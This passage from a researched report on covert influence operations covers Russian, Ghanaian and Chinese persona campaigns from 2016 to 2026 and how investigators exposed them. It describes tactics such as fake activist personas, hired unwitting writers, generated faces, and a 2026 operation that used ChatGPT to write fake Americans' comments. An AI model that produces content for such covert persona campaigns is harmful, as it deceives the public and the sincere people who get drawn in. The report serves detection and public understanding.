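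The agency's awkward English played little part in exposing it. The BlackMattersUS contact page told readers, "You are exactly that person, who can help us", and James still thought the site looked legitimate. Some activists caught a fake group early by asking who its organisers were. After a police officer in Minnesota killed Philando Castile in 2016, a page named "Don't Shoot" attracted huge interest in a protest. Local activists became suspicious because they knew none of the supposed organisers, and they took over the event (DCist, 2018). Tetreault calls this "relational knowledge" and describes Black Lives Matter activists in Minneapolis and Baltimore who used it successfully.

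### Agency accounts on both sides of #BlackLivesMatter

A group at the University of Washington studied the agency's accounts by accident. The researchers had collected tweets about shootings for a paper on how activists argued over #BlackLivesMatter. Weeks after the paper came out in November 2017, they saw the list of 2,752 agency accounts that Twitter had given Congress and recognised several names, including some they had featured in the paper.

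In *Acting the Part*, Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018) went back to the same data, 58.8 million tweets from 31 December 2015 to 5 October 2016 that contained words such as "gunman" or "shooting". Of these, 248,719 also contained "BlackLivesMatter", "BlueLivesMatter" (a slogan supporting the police) or "AllLivesMatter". The researchers kept the 22,020 accounts that had retweeted or been retweeted at least twice in total, and mapped the 58,698 retweets between them.

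An algorithm that looks for groups of accounts within which retweets circulate found two large clusters, which together held 91.7% of the accounts. The most common hashtag in users' profiles was #BlackLivesMatter in one cluster and #Trump2016 in the other. Of the accounts on Twitter's list, 96 had used at least one of the slogans, and 29 were active enough to appear in the two clusters, 22 on the left and seven on the right.

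Retweets of agency accounts made up only 3.3% of the total, but two of the accounts, @BleepThePolice and @Crystal1Johnson, were among the ten most retweeted in the left-leaning cluster. Agency posts spread within each cluster and very rarely crossed from one to the other.

The researchers read the accounts' tweets and recovered 234 snapshots of their timelines from the Internet Archive, since Twitter had taken the originals down. They found four kinds of profile: proud Black Americans, proud white conservatives, supposed grassroots organisations or news outlets on the left, and similar ones on the right. Many posts made no political argument. Accounts on the left celebrated Black History Month and shared appeals for missing people, while those on the right honoured veterans and posted about Thanksgiving. Personas on the same side chatted with and retweeted one another. The BlackMattersUS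 site listed one persona, Crystal Johnson, as a staff writer and said she had an internship at a local television station.

Other posts were much harsher. Left-wing personas insulted the police, and right-wing ones called Black Lives Matter hateful, so each group fit the other side's worst stereotype of it. One persona circulated animated images that supposedly showed a New York police officer sexually assaulting a Black teenager. When other users debunked them, BlackMattersUS published an article disputing the corrections, and the persona eventually apologised for being "furious and stoned". Arif and colleagues concluded that the operators were improvising within a set of rules, which neither a bot nor a fixed script could easily do.

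The study covers only tweets that combined the slogans with words about shootings, so it can't represent the whole movement's discussion. The researchers did not try to measure whether the accounts changed anyone's mind, and they warned against reading much into the split of 22 to seven. They relied entirely on Twitter's list to choose accounts and could not check how Twitter had compiled it. The list included at least one false positive, an American with no connection to the agency.

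The researchers were specialists who had analysed this conversation closely without noticing the agency. At least one of them had retweeted one of its personas, as had Twitter's chief executive. Even when they had the list of the agency's accounts, they kept doubting that some of the left-wing ones were fake, because the posts expressed values they shared. This is an anecdote about one team, but it is strong evidence that careful reading alone won't reliably expose a good persona.

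### Work shared with sincere participants

Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019), in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, used Twitter's fuller archive of the agency's tweets to put these accounts in context. About 300 accounts imitated Black activists or white conservatives. They produced roughly a third of the agency's English-language tweets but received 85% of the retweets, about 18.5 million. Pretending to belong to a movement was by far the agency's most successful tactic. *Engaging with others*, a separate study of the agency's tweets from 2015 to 2017, found that interacting with outsiders was key to introducing new accounts.

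Starbird and colleagues argue that researchers pay too much attention to bots and paid trolls. They say influence operations are often the shared work of operators and sincere believers in a cause, who may not know the operators exist. Black Lives Matter was an "unwitting host" for the agency, which first tweeted about the movement some 18 months after it began. On the right, the agency cultivated the Patriotic Journalist Network, an American group that coordinated its members' tweets and automated some of them. Agency accounts retweeted one influential member more than 1,140 times, and that member followed at least seven of those accounts.

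The Network's members were Americans promoting their own politics, but they would have looked more coordinated than many of the agency's personas. This is a problem for anyone who relies on signs of coordination to detect covert campaigns.

The same paper describes a different mix of accounts in a campaign against the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in Syria. Most of the accounts attacking the group seemed to belong to genuine activists, so removing fake accounts would have left most of the campaign in place. These activists had learned to tag one another whenever someone praised the White Helmets. A few prominent accounts appeared to belong to agents of governments or armed groups, but the researchers found little evidence that anyone was giving orders.

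Starbird and colleagues therefore doubt that rules against coordinated inauthentic behaviour can deal with an operation once sincere people have taken it up. They suggest that platforms could judge a campaign by its strategic intent, but concede that this would mean acting against posts by sincere activists. WPSU's *Crowdsourcing Reality* (2026), a radio programme about Starbird's work, has since applied the term "participatory disinformation" more broadly, to a false accusation that an online crowd assembled after a bombing. That usage makes sense for studying rumours but is less helpful for finding operators, since a crowd can behave this way without an operator.

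### Seven minutes as an administrator

Facebook faced this problem early, when it removed the "Resisters" page in July 2018. It started from two links between the page and the agency. One of them, a shared event, was weak evidence by itself because any sympathiser could have shared it.

The page's list of past administrators was more revealing, because it showed that an agency account had been an administrator for seven minutes. DFRLab attributes this to an operator who used the wrong account, realised the mistake and hurried to undo it. Facebook traced the rest of the 32 pages and accounts from this page. Only four of the 32 had a substantial following: "Resisters", "Aztlan Warriors", "Black Elevation" and "Mindful Being". Together the pages had more than 290,000 followers, had created about 30 events and had spent about $11,000 on advertisements.

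The investigation depended on that slip because the operators had removed most of the clues that had exposed the agency before. Facebook and DFRLab both compared the new pages with the agency's earlier work.

| Possible clue | The agency's earlier accounts | The pages removed in July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for advertisements | Some in roubles | US and Canadian dollars, with paid third parties placing advertisements |
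| Internet addresses | Sometimes Russian | No Russian addresses found |
| Phone numbers | Some Russian | Internet phone services |
| Organisers' absence from their own rallies | Unexplained | Excuses, and attempts to recruit local representatives |
| Original writing | Frequent, with mistakes typical of Russian speakers | Rare, with most posts consisting of images or copied text |
| Views on Russia | Regular support for Russian foreign policy | One post that mentioned Russia at all |

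Some of the disguises were clumsy. "Resisters" once announced that it would miss its own protest because its team would be at another one, and its followers were displeased. Other signs, such as the use of internet phone services and software that hides a user's location, would not have distinguished an operator from a real activist. HuffPost points out that activists commonly use both because white supremacists may publish their personal details.

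DFRLab received the names of the eight pages a day before the removal and looked for language clues in the little original text they contained. A 33-word job advertisement by "Resisters" said the movement "came together on the wake" of Trump's election and that "Trump regime is illegitimate". Another post complained of people who "steal a land and then tell who can and who cannot live here". Russian has no equivalent of "a" and "the", so its speakers often misplace or omit them in English.

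These mistakes suggest that a native speaker of a Slavic language wrote the posts, but millions of them live in the United States, and some go to protests. DFRLab also knew before it began its analysis that Facebook considered the pages fake. The language analysis supported the case for a Russian operator but did not identify one, and Facebook still declined to say who was responsible.

### The organisers of "No Unite the Right 2"

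When Facebook removed "Resisters", it also deleted "No Unite the Right 2 – DC", the event page for a protest against a white supremacist rally in Washington on 12 August. Five legitimate pages were co-hosting the event, and the organisers were furious.

Brendan Orsinger, a Washington activist, had been an administrator of "Resisters" for several months. He told Vice that he approached the page in January about a protest against Trump's State of the Union address, but HuffPost reports that someone from the page approached him. A few days after the protest, an administrator who went by "Mary", whose profile described a Black woman, invited him to help run the page. He found it curious that a feminist page wanted a man. When he suggested meeting, Mary put him off, and he respected this because many activists have good reasons to stay in the background. He noticed none of the language errors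 that DFRLab later listed. He now believes Mary was part of the operation, but he told HuffPost that many of the people behind the page were real activists.

Orsinger's role also makes the list of administrators a less reliable clue. He was a genuine activist who had run "Resisters" for far longer than the agency's account had, so an investigator who treated every administrator as an operator would have wrongly identified him as one.

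"Resisters" created the event page, as Facebook said, although this was briefly disputed. Dylan Petrohilos, one of the organisers, said that a real group, Workers Against Racism, had founded the event. But that group said "Resisters" had invited it to co-host an existing event, and Shut It Down DC, the coalition behind the protest, then agreed that "Resisters" had created the page.

Mark Lance of Shut It Down DC told NPR, in a report carried by WGBH, that activists had been planning the protest since June, mostly offline and through people they had known for years. Chelsea Manning, the former army analyst and activist, said that people in Washington and Charlottesville had been discussing it since at least February. Between 15 and 20 groups were involved, and they had permits. Nobody heard from Mary after Petrohilos took over the event page, which the coalition filled with its own messages,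 graphics and videos.

Facebook gave the organisers almost no warning. At 9:26 on the evening before the removal, an employee emailed Orsinger to "set up time to discuss an event", without mentioning fake accounts or deletion. Some organisers thought the emails looked like phishing. Facebook sent a longer explanation only after the page had gone, telling Orsinger that the removal had "nothing to do with you or your Page" and offering to help publicise a replacement.

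Facebook said it deleted the event because an inauthentic page had created it. It told Vice that it would normally have finished investigating before publishing anything, but that a protest was due the following week and it was "not taking any chances". Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, also gave the protest as the reason for going public, according to Gizmodo (2018). The upcoming protest explains the rush to publish better than the decision to delete the event. The organisers pointed out that Facebook could have blocked "Resisters" and left the event alone.

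The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018), a digital-rights group, objected that Facebook had given the real organisers no chance to present evidence or dispute the decision. The EFF also rejected Facebook's statement that the organisers had "unwittingly" built interest in the event, because they knew they were organising a protest. Both descriptions are accurate, since the organisers knew what they were protesting against but didn't know the truth about Mary.

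EFF had in mind a precedent from 2010, when Facebook removed the page "We Are All Khaled Said" because its administrator was using a false name. After campaigners intervened, Facebook restored the page on condition that someone else took over as administrator. It was later used to call for the protests that began Egypt's revolution. The Washington event already had genuine administrators, but Facebook didn't offer them the option of taking over.

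Much of the damage came from the publicity. Petrohilos told HuffPost that "instead of continuing to organize our protest", they were answering calls from reporters asking whether they were Russia. In *Was It Racist for Facebook to Take Down a Page* (Sunshine, 2018), April Goggans of Black Lives Matter DC said that the deletion had cut the organisers off from people they had reached and reinforced opponents' belief that the movement was illegitimate. She also thought Facebook had acted partly because Black Lives Matter was a co-host, citing a wider pattern of complaints from Black activists about the company's moderation but no direct evidence about this decision.

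Some critics misstated what Facebook had said. Cory Doctorow, in *Facebook takes down a legitimate anti-far-right protest page*, wrote that the company had "loudly accused the organizers of being paid Russian trolls", but Facebook had called their pages legitimate and declined to name Russia as the culprit. EFF had to correct its own article on whether Facebook had blamed Russia. Several news outlets had made the same mistake, which was easy to make because of how Facebook released its findings.

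The coalition quickly set up a new event page, which attracted almost as many people as the old one. On 12 August, thousands of counter-protesters faced about two dozen white supremacists. NPR concluded that the takedown's clearest effect was to confuse organisers and would-be protesters, which may have been what the operators wanted.

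## Staff who did not know their employer: Ghana and Peace Data, 2020

In 2020 investigators exposed two operations that recruited people by offering them jobs. One employed young Ghanaians to post about race and rights in the United States. The other commissioned freelance journalists to write for Peace Data, a left-wing news site. Facebook linked both to people associated with the Internet Research Agency's past activity. According to the fact-checking site GhanaFact, Facebook concluded that the operators had outsourced the Ghanaian work to look more credible, avoid language errors and make attribution harder.

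### An office near Accra

Eliminating Barriers for the Liberation of Africa (EBLA) presented itself as a human-rights organisation. *IRA in Ghana*, a report by Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) for the network-analysis firm Graphika, called the operation "Double Deceit" because its managers seem to have deceived their own staff as well as American readers.

EBLA registered in June 2019 and rented a walled compound in a quiet district near Accra. Its manager called himself Mr Amara, claimed to be South African and told recruits that the job was online activism. A months-long CNN investigation found that he was Seth Wiredu, a Ghanaian who lived in Russia.

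Sixteen Ghanaians, mostly in their twenties, worked around a table at the compound, and some lived rent-free in an apartment nearby. EBLA gave them mobile phones rather than laptops. They talked to one another on Telegram, an encrypted messaging app that few Ghanaians use. They received topics to post about, such as police brutality, and American articles to read. They were told to post in the late afternoon and at night, when Americans would be online. Every week they reported how many people their accounts had reached, and they gave Wiredu their passwords. He promised bonuses and higher pay if the accounts grew significantly.

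One employee told CNN she had "no idea" she would be working as a Russian troll. But the staff must have known about some of the deception, because they were running accounts from Ghana while claiming to be in Florida, Brooklyn and New Orleans. One account holder posed as the cousin of an African American who had died in police custody. Facebook said that some of the local staff took part wittingly and others unwittingly. Even the unwitting ones may have been unaware only of who was paying them.

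Most of the staff's posts celebrated Black beauty, history and achievement, and others dealt with racism and police violence. A few were more extreme, including one that called for someone to "take that Senator out", meaning a Kentucky state senator. They rarely mentioned the coming presidential election.

Late in 2019 Wiredu filled at least eight positions in Nigeria, and the new staff shared an office in Lagos. The following January EBLA advertised on LinkedIn for a local coordinator in Charleston, South Carolina. It failed to hire anyone, according to Darren Linvill, a Clemson University professor who was already tracking its accounts.

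### How investigators traced the Ghanaian accounts

Nimmo and colleagues credit Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren with the first lead. In July 2019, Linvill noticed a suspicious set of accounts on Twitter and reported them to the company. After Twitter closed them, he found a second set in September. Both sets covered the same themes as the agency's earlier accounts and interacted heavily with accounts Linvill had already identified as Russian, but they gave their location as Ghana. Linvill told The Washington Post that most of the accounts belonged to real people, which he called "the best way to hide your disinformation".

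CNN worked with the Clemson researchers and supplied evidence that could not be found in the posts. Its reporters interviewed staff, identified Wiredu and, in March 2020, watched from nearby as he met his employees. Someone at the meeting said Wiredu had told them to create new accounts and give him the passwords. Wiredu admitted to CNN that he had used a false name, but denied ever working for the agency and said he funded EBLA from his own income. Ghanaian security sources said all the money came from Russia.

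Ghana's security services raided EBLA's compound on 6 February, before the platforms acted, because their cyber unit had become suspicious of the group. Officers made employees lie on the ground at gunpoint, interrogated them and confiscated the phones. The accounts stopped posting that day. Twitter suspended its part of the network at the end of the month, after tips from CNN and Clemson, and Facebook removed the rest on 12 March.

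| Platform | What the company removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 49 accounts and 69 pages | About 13,500 |
| Instagram | 85 accounts | About 265,000, some 65% of them in the United States |
| Twitter | 71 accounts | About 68,000 |

Gleicher (2020), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia*, writes that Facebook found the network through an internal investigation before the US elections and that CNN's reporting helped later. He linked the network to activity that Facebook had removed in April, July and November 2018. The July removal had included "Resisters", which Facebook now attributed to the agency.

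Graphika analysed the accounts after its partners had found them. It found that 93% of the tweets came from Twitter's Android app, which fits the employees' statements that they were given phones. Some posts about America carried location tags from Accra or its suburbs, and Facebook's public information about several pages showed that their managers were in Ghana. Accounts in the network had mentioned or retweeted 47 of the 71 Twitter accounts.

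After the Twitter suspensions, the network's Instagram accounts changed their names all at once. One called "racists_busted" became a version of "Mrs Magic". The new names were a poor disguise, because the accounts still had old posts urging readers to follow them under the previous names.

### Peace Data's invented editors

Peace Data started in December 2019 by copying articles from left-wing and anti-Western sites, and began publishing original English articles in mid-March 2020. In *IRA Again*, Nimmo, François and colleagues counted more than 500 English articles and more than 200 Arabic ones between February and August 2020. The writers were real people commissioned by editors with fake identities.

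One of these personas, "Alex Lacusta", privately messaged Jack Delaney on Twitter in July 2020. Delaney was a 26-year-old in Brooklyn who had lost his restaurant job early in the pandemic. He recalls in CounterPunch's *It's Time To Nationalize Social Media And Big Tech* (2020) that Lacusta first offered $200 to $250 an article, then cut the rate to $100 to $150 but said a regular column was possible. Delaney wrote three articles for $100 each, according to CNN's *How an American who lost his job due to Covid-19 got roped* (2020).

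Peace Data paid Laura Walters, a New Zealand journalist living in Britain, $250 for an article on Chinese influence in her home country, in which she also mentioned Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine* (Wanless and Walters, 2020), which she co-wrote, says the site deceived more than twenty journalists. The operators also advertised on freelance job sites. One advertisement offered a fixed $75 an article and asked for at least ten "freelancers with the lowest rates".

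Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) describes a network of 13 accounts and two pages that spent about $480 on advertisements. The company's automated systems had already disabled some of the accounts. About 14,000 people followed the pages, but the English one had just over 200 followers. Facebook's first lead was an FBI tip about the network's activity outside Facebook. Twitter suspended five accounts, as Deguara reported for the New Zealand news site Stuff.

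Twitter blamed "Russian state actors" for Peace Data, while Facebook pointed to the agency (Silverman, 2020, *Peace Data, an apparent Russian disinformation outlet, tried to recruit me*). Peace Data denied any connection with Russia and suggested that the FBI had staged the affair.

Facebook also found that the operators had tried to get permission to run political advertisements in the United States, partly through unwitting users. Facebook's systems had repeatedly rejected the Ghanaian network's political advertisements because it lacked that permission. A real American could therefore give an operator access that a fake account couldn't easily get.

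Facebook shared the network with Graphika before removing it. Graphika examined six portraits of editors and staff members and concluded that all were computer-generated, the first it had seen on accounts linked to the agency. When the analysts overlaid the faces, the eyes lined up, as they do in pictures from the type of image generator the operators had used. Two of the men wore glasses with mismatched frames. Lacusta tweeted only on weekdays, within a shift of about eight hours.

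On Facebook, Lacusta shared articles in groups for democratic socialists, environmentalists and people who wanted to leave the Democratic Party. Only about 5% of the English articles were mainly about the US election or its candidates, but Graphika thought the operators were building a left-wing audience that they could steer away from Joe Biden. Reuters' *Russian operation masqueraded as right-wing news site* revealed that people associated with the agency also ran a right-wing counterpart, the Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens.

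Few people read Peace Data. Of 323 articles that Wanless and Walters checked with an audience-measuring tool, 96% had fewer than 100 shares on social media. Graphika suspected artificial likes on the Arabic page, which looked more popular. One of its posts received eight likes on 19 May and more than 9,600 when the page posted it again the next day.

The operators tried to reach more readers through established left-wing publications. They sent all three of Delaney's articles to the magazine *CounterPunch*, which ran none. They also asked *In These Times* what it would cost to publish there and encouraged contributors to pitch the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, according to The Daily Beast's *Leaked Documents Show Russian Trolls Tried to Infiltrate Left-Wing Media* (2020). Neither magazine showed interest. A smaller site, Popular Resistance, republished five Peace Data articles.

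### What the freelancers noticed

Before he accepted, Delaney read the Peace Data editors' social media profiles and some of the site's articles, and looked at who else wrote for it. The contributors included left-wing journalists and people with verified Twitter accounts, which reassured him. This was a sensible check, but the operators were paying for real contributors, and each writer they recruited made the site look safer to the next one.

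Other clues appeared after Delaney agreed to write. On 22 July he noticed that Lacusta and another editor, "Albert Popescu", had eerily similar profile pictures. Lacusta's emails sometimes lacked prepositions or confused singular and plural, though Delaney had seen busy editors at legitimate publications make mistakes too. He also recalled being paid from three different PayPal accounts.

Walters dealt with "Alice Schultz", who used a Gmail address and got the site's web address wrong several times. Schultz thanked her for the article and wrote that it was hard to believe how "totalitarian countries like China (or Russia)" could meddle in strong democracies. Walters told Stuff that she had no reason to suspect anything at the time.

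Editorial interference was a clearer warning for some writers. Colin Munro Wood, an experienced freelancer in New York State, had an editor who admitted to being outside the United States and did not want him to criticise Donald Trump or support Biden. Wood began to suspect "a different kind of agenda", according to a New York Times interview quoted in HotAir's *A freelance writer learns he was working for the Russians* (2020). In Reuters' *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign*, a journalist who wrote about Turkey and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, said the editors kept asking for more politics "with a particular spin".

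But other writers told Reuters that nobody had openly steered them, and the site published many attacks on Trump. A contributor who compared notes might have been confused. All the writers Reuters contacted said they had not known about the Russian backing until Facebook's announcement. Delaney and Walters each found out when a reporter contacted them.

### What the writing could not hide

An operator who hires fluent writers with local knowledge avoids "the kind of tells that can expose an operation", said Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, in a comment quoted in Newser's *How a US Journalist Became a Tool of Russian Trolls*. Hiring such writers worked well at Peace Data. Delaney's articles could have appeared on any independent left-wing site, and Graphika found no sign that the freelancers were insincere. In Ghana the staff wrote some posts themselves, but their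 most popular ones, including one with more than 125,000 likes, were copies of posts that had already done well elsewhere. In both operations, real people wrote most of the words for their own reasons.

The Ghanaian network still left many coordination and infrastructure signals that did not depend on how well its staff wrote. Its accounts promoted one another, contacted known Russian accounts and shared a stock of images. The operators needed dozens of accounts to reach an audience, and every extra account gave investigators another connection to find. The staff also carelessly revealed their location, perhaps because they thought they had nothing to hide.

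Peace Data left the platforms much less evidence. Its writers used their own names and had no need to coordinate with one another, and the operators recruited in private messages and on job sites. Facebook had only 13 accounts to find, and it began investigating after a tip from outside. Graphika found useful clues in the editors' working hours and matching portraits, but only after Facebook had told it where to look.

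The operators still made language errors in their emails to contributors, made odd payments and asked for a political slant, but outside researchers would not normally see these signs. Graphika said hiring writers had created "a pool of witnesses", and the Ghanaian staff were witnesses too. Both groups told reporters how the operations worked, but usually after someone else had found the operation. Facebook did not say how the FBI had learned of Peace Data, so a suspicious contributor may have played a part.

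### How recruits could have checked

EBLA's staff could have started by checking its website. The group said "members and individuals like you" funded it, but all its donation buttons were in test mode, so nobody could donate through them. The site listed one project as having raised $231.52 billion, more than three times Ghana's annual economic output. Much of the page was placeholder text in Latin. The site also carried news stories from 2017, two years before EBLA said it was founded.

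This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Graphika found the same project descriptions on other apparent charities' sites, two of which claimed the same impossible sums. EBLA may have bought a website template and never finished it, as a small genuine charity might. The better question was who paid for the compound, the phones, the apartment and sixteen people's wages if the site couldn't take donations. Employees could also have asked Mr Amara for identification, the names of EBLA's donors, and the reason a group devoted to Africa's liberation wanted so many posts about the United States. Several had heard their supposedly South African manager speak Russian.

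The freelancers could have searched the web for their editors' portraits. Business Insider's *A Twitter DM and the promise of money* (2020) found the portrait of "Jake Sullivan", Peace Data's chief editor, in only one other place, the website of a Russian shipping company, where he appeared as a satisfied customer named "Sergey". Graphika judged the portrait to be computer-generated, so "Sergey" was probably invented too. A search would have been less useful for a generated face that nobody had used before.

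Asking for a video call would have been a better test. After the exposure, a supposed associate editor answered Reuters by email but refused to speak by phone or video. A phone call alone would have proved little, because the agency's "Taylor" had spoken to the trainer Omowale Adewale many times.

Wanless and Walters advise journalists to research a small publication's ownership, editorial line and editors before writing for it, and to be wary of unsolicited commissions. These checks would seldom have let a recruit trace an employer to St. Petersburg, but they could have shown that it was lying about itself, which is enough reason to turn down the work. However, many of the people Peace Data approached badly needed the money. Walters, who had lost full-time work in the pandemic, said that a freelancer has to "operate on a basis of trust to a certain degree".

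## Fake locals in real disputes: rare earths in 2022 and data centres in 2026

In 2022 the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage posed as worried Texans to oppose a factory. It had already attacked Chinese dissidents and American foreign policy, but according to *The CCP's information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas* (Zhang, 2022), it had never before targeted a company for strategic reasons. The cybersecurity firm Mandiant, which calls the network Dragonbridge, also found the campaign at about the same time.

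The fake accounts targeted Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian company and the only significant producer of rare earths outside China. These metals are used in electric vehicles, semiconductors and weapons. In June 2022 Lynas announced a further $120 million Pentagon contract to support a processing plant in Texas, and the accounts began posting more often.

The operators reused a grievance from Malaysia, where residents and activists had protested in 2019 about radioactive waste from a Lynas refinery. Later reviews, including one by the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that the company complied with the rules. A persona called "Joy Greene" combined a photograph of the 2019 protests with pictures of medical conditions unrelated to Lynas, including one of a child near a mine in Guatemala. In May 2022, another persona invited people to protests that activists had planned for 2019.

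The personas complained to American readers about the plant's effects on their health and environment. They also reused real politicians' comments on President Biden's decision to speed up domestic mineral production, according to SC Media. SecurityWeek reported that some posted in a public Facebook group called "STOP LYNAS!". Mandiant found that in June the network also began attacking two companies with plans in North America, Canada's Appia Rare Earths & Uranium and the American firm USA Rare Earth.

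### Links between the fake Texans

The investigators had a head start because Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, where Zhang works, had both followed the network since 2019. Zhang thinks the Lynas accounts belonged to the network because they had previously promoted attacks on Yan Limeng, a Chinese virologist, reused profile pictures from accounts that Twitter had already suspended, and posted in patterns that resembled the network's earlier ones.

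The accounts also stood out to anyone who followed news about Lynas. Within a few days they replied to every tweet that used the hashtag #Lynas, and they sometimes lectured people talking to Mark Lynas, an environmental writer with no connection to the company. Amanda Lacaze, the company's chief executive, told The Japan Times (2022) that the fake posts were easy to spot because "the messages are exactly the same".

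Fluent AI text would remove that last clue, but it would still be odd for a Texan worried about radioactive waste to have recently shown so much interest in a Chinese virologist.

Few people responded to the campaign on any platform. One Facebook post received 126 likes, but the account had never received any interaction before, and Zhang could not tell whether the likes were genuine. Someone running an apparently real investment account replied that they had not known about the pollution allegations and were shocked. Twitter's search also ranked the network's posts among the top results for "Lynas pollution", so people may have read them without liking them. But the operators wanted protests in the United States and didn't get them, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining*.

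### Hired protesters in Washington

Another pro-Chinese campaign may have solved that problem by paying for protests. Mandiant calls it HaiEnergy and tracks it separately from Dragonbridge, although the two have shared some material. *Pro-PRC HaiEnergy Campaign Exploits U.S. News Outlets via Newswire Services* (Serabian, Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues, 2023) describes two small demonstrations in Washington, around June and September 2022. One was supposedly a response to an international summit on religious freedom, and the other to an American ban on goods from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where US officials accuse the government of repressing the Uyghur minority. The protesters also chanted and carried signs about American problems such as racial discrimination.

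One of the protests drew only about a dozen people, according to KRDO, a regional news site. The hired protesters included self-described musicians and actors from the Washington area who apparently did not know who they were working for. The turnout hardly mattered because the aim was to get videos, which HaiEnergy's accounts then shared. A press-release service also published articles about the protests, and identical copies appeared on subdomains of real American newspapers' websites.

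Mandiant noticed that nobody outside the campaign and its paid promoters had mentioned either protest. It used details in the videos to identify who had produced them, and then obtained information that an unnamed client had commissioned the same source to stage both.

That client's identity is less certain, but Mandiant suspects it was the campaign, which used at least 72 fake news sites on infrastructure belonging to Shanghai Haixun Technology, a public relations firm. In 2022 Mandiant could not tell whether Haixun knew about the campaign. It then found that a Haixun account on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, had hired people to promote the campaign's content, and that the account and the freelancers had reviewed each other. This is good evidence that Haixun bought publicity, but Mandiant acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that Haixun paid the protesters.

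### "Data Center Bandwagon"

By early 2026 operators in China had a much bigger American dispute to join. The AI industry was building data centres across the country, and many people living nearby objected to the noise, water use and electricity costs. OpenAI named the operators' campaign "Data Center Bandwagon".

The operators wrote their prompts to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, the standard script of mainland China, and asked for comments in English from Americans of various backgrounds. They used software that hid their location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. OpenAI thinks they worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It did not name the company.

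Much of the material concerned capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high. The people running the campaign gave ChatGPT a regional newspaper's reporting on auction prices and asked for comic strips about it. They also wanted comments that blamed data centres for rising demand and stressed that ordinary households would pay. Fake accounts on X then posted the results beside links to real news stories.

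The campaign's claims were largely accurate, and the deception was about who was making them. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) notes that the grid operator PJM's auction for 2027/2028 reached the maximum permitted price and still fell short of the operator's reliability target.

The operators' work reports revealed methods that an outsider could not have learned from posts such as their cartoon about electricity bills. One report that they uploaded to ChatGPT described a patient strategy for Facebook, which was to build trustworthy personas around everyday life, have them interact with one another, and combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements. The operators also discussed how to keep the accounts from being removed.

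The same operators also asked ChatGPT for messages to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to talk about American policy failures. In the messages, they posed as Chinese immigrants in the country. OpenAI considered this a new tactic but didn't report whether anyone answered. The operators also targeted Chinese dissidents abroad, though ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them, Li Ying.

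### "Tech and Tariffs"

OpenAI banned a second group of ChatGPT accounts for a campaign it called "Tech and Tariffs". The operators, probably also in China, asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons that accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate the technology industry. They told it to show President Trump in the cartoons but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments.

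OpenAI had meanwhile noticed other accounts on X claiming that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI says was false. None of them appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so the company's records of prompts could not expose them. It connected them to "Tech and Tariffs" through their behaviour on X:

- **Reposts.** Accounts that complained of stolen data reposted a ChatGPT-written post from the other group about American intelligence agencies hacking mobile networks.
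- **Quotes.** Accounts from both groups quoted the same post, by an unrelated verified user, within a few hours of each other.
- **Creation dates.** All the accounts that quoted this post dated from late 2025. They had few or no followers and had posted very little at the time.

None of these would prove much alone. But OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the verified user's post, and all of them looked fake. Several unconnected sets of fake accounts would be unlikely to choose the same post on the same day. X had also suspended the accounts independently of OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI still called the connection only likely.

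One account had shared images of the Philippine president that also appeared in an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI said this was not enough to show that the same people ran both operations.

The Category One rating applies only to "Tech and Tariffs". OpenAI did not rate "Data Center Bandwagon" separately in its written report and said only that it found no evidence of "meaningful breakout". CyberScoop reported that the two campaigns scored 1 and 2. A 2 would make sense for the data-centre campaign if its posts appeared on several platforms, as OpenAI says they did.

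### A company with data centres to build

OpenAI has an obvious interest in this dispute. It plans to lease eight gigawatts of computing capacity in Ohio for 20 years, according to *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* (Burke, 2026). CyberScoop called the company "not a neutral party", and TechSpot noted that a sceptic would expect OpenAI to present opposition to data centres as a Chinese campaign. Only OpenAI has the prompts and the work reports, so outsiders can't check how it identified the operators.

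But they can check the posts. In late August, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) pointed out that X's owner, Elon Musk, also depends on data centres for his AI businesses. X's screenshots showed the hashtag #capacityauction, which OpenAI had listed in June.

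Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who spotted the Ghanaian accounts in 2019, searched for the hashtag in an archive that keeps posts from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. The posts linked to local news about the auction or showed cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich. Linvill told Business Insider that "no real humans saw these posts". X's announcement about them had 3.2 million views by the start of September.

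Linvill's search covered one hashtag on one platform, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the whole campaign. But the posts closely match OpenAI's description, so the campaign very likely existed, and OpenAI was very likely right about its lack of impact. The accounts on X also fell far short of the long-lived personas the operators had planned.

OpenAI's statements about the operation's impact deserve some extra weight because they don't help its case for building data centres. The company wrote that the operators had exploited "existing public concerns". Ben Nimmo, who now leads threat investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded, according to NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*.

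The company's interest may have had more effect on its decision to publish, given Nimmo's own warning that publicity can help a small operation spread. OpenAI said the campaigns were worth publishing because they showed what Chinese operators were testing, and it compared them with the attacks on Lynas. China's 2021 five-year plan had named rare-earth materials as a priority, and the recommendations for the next plan did the same for AI. These priorities make the motive plausible, but they don't show who ordered the cartoons.

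### What other researchers found

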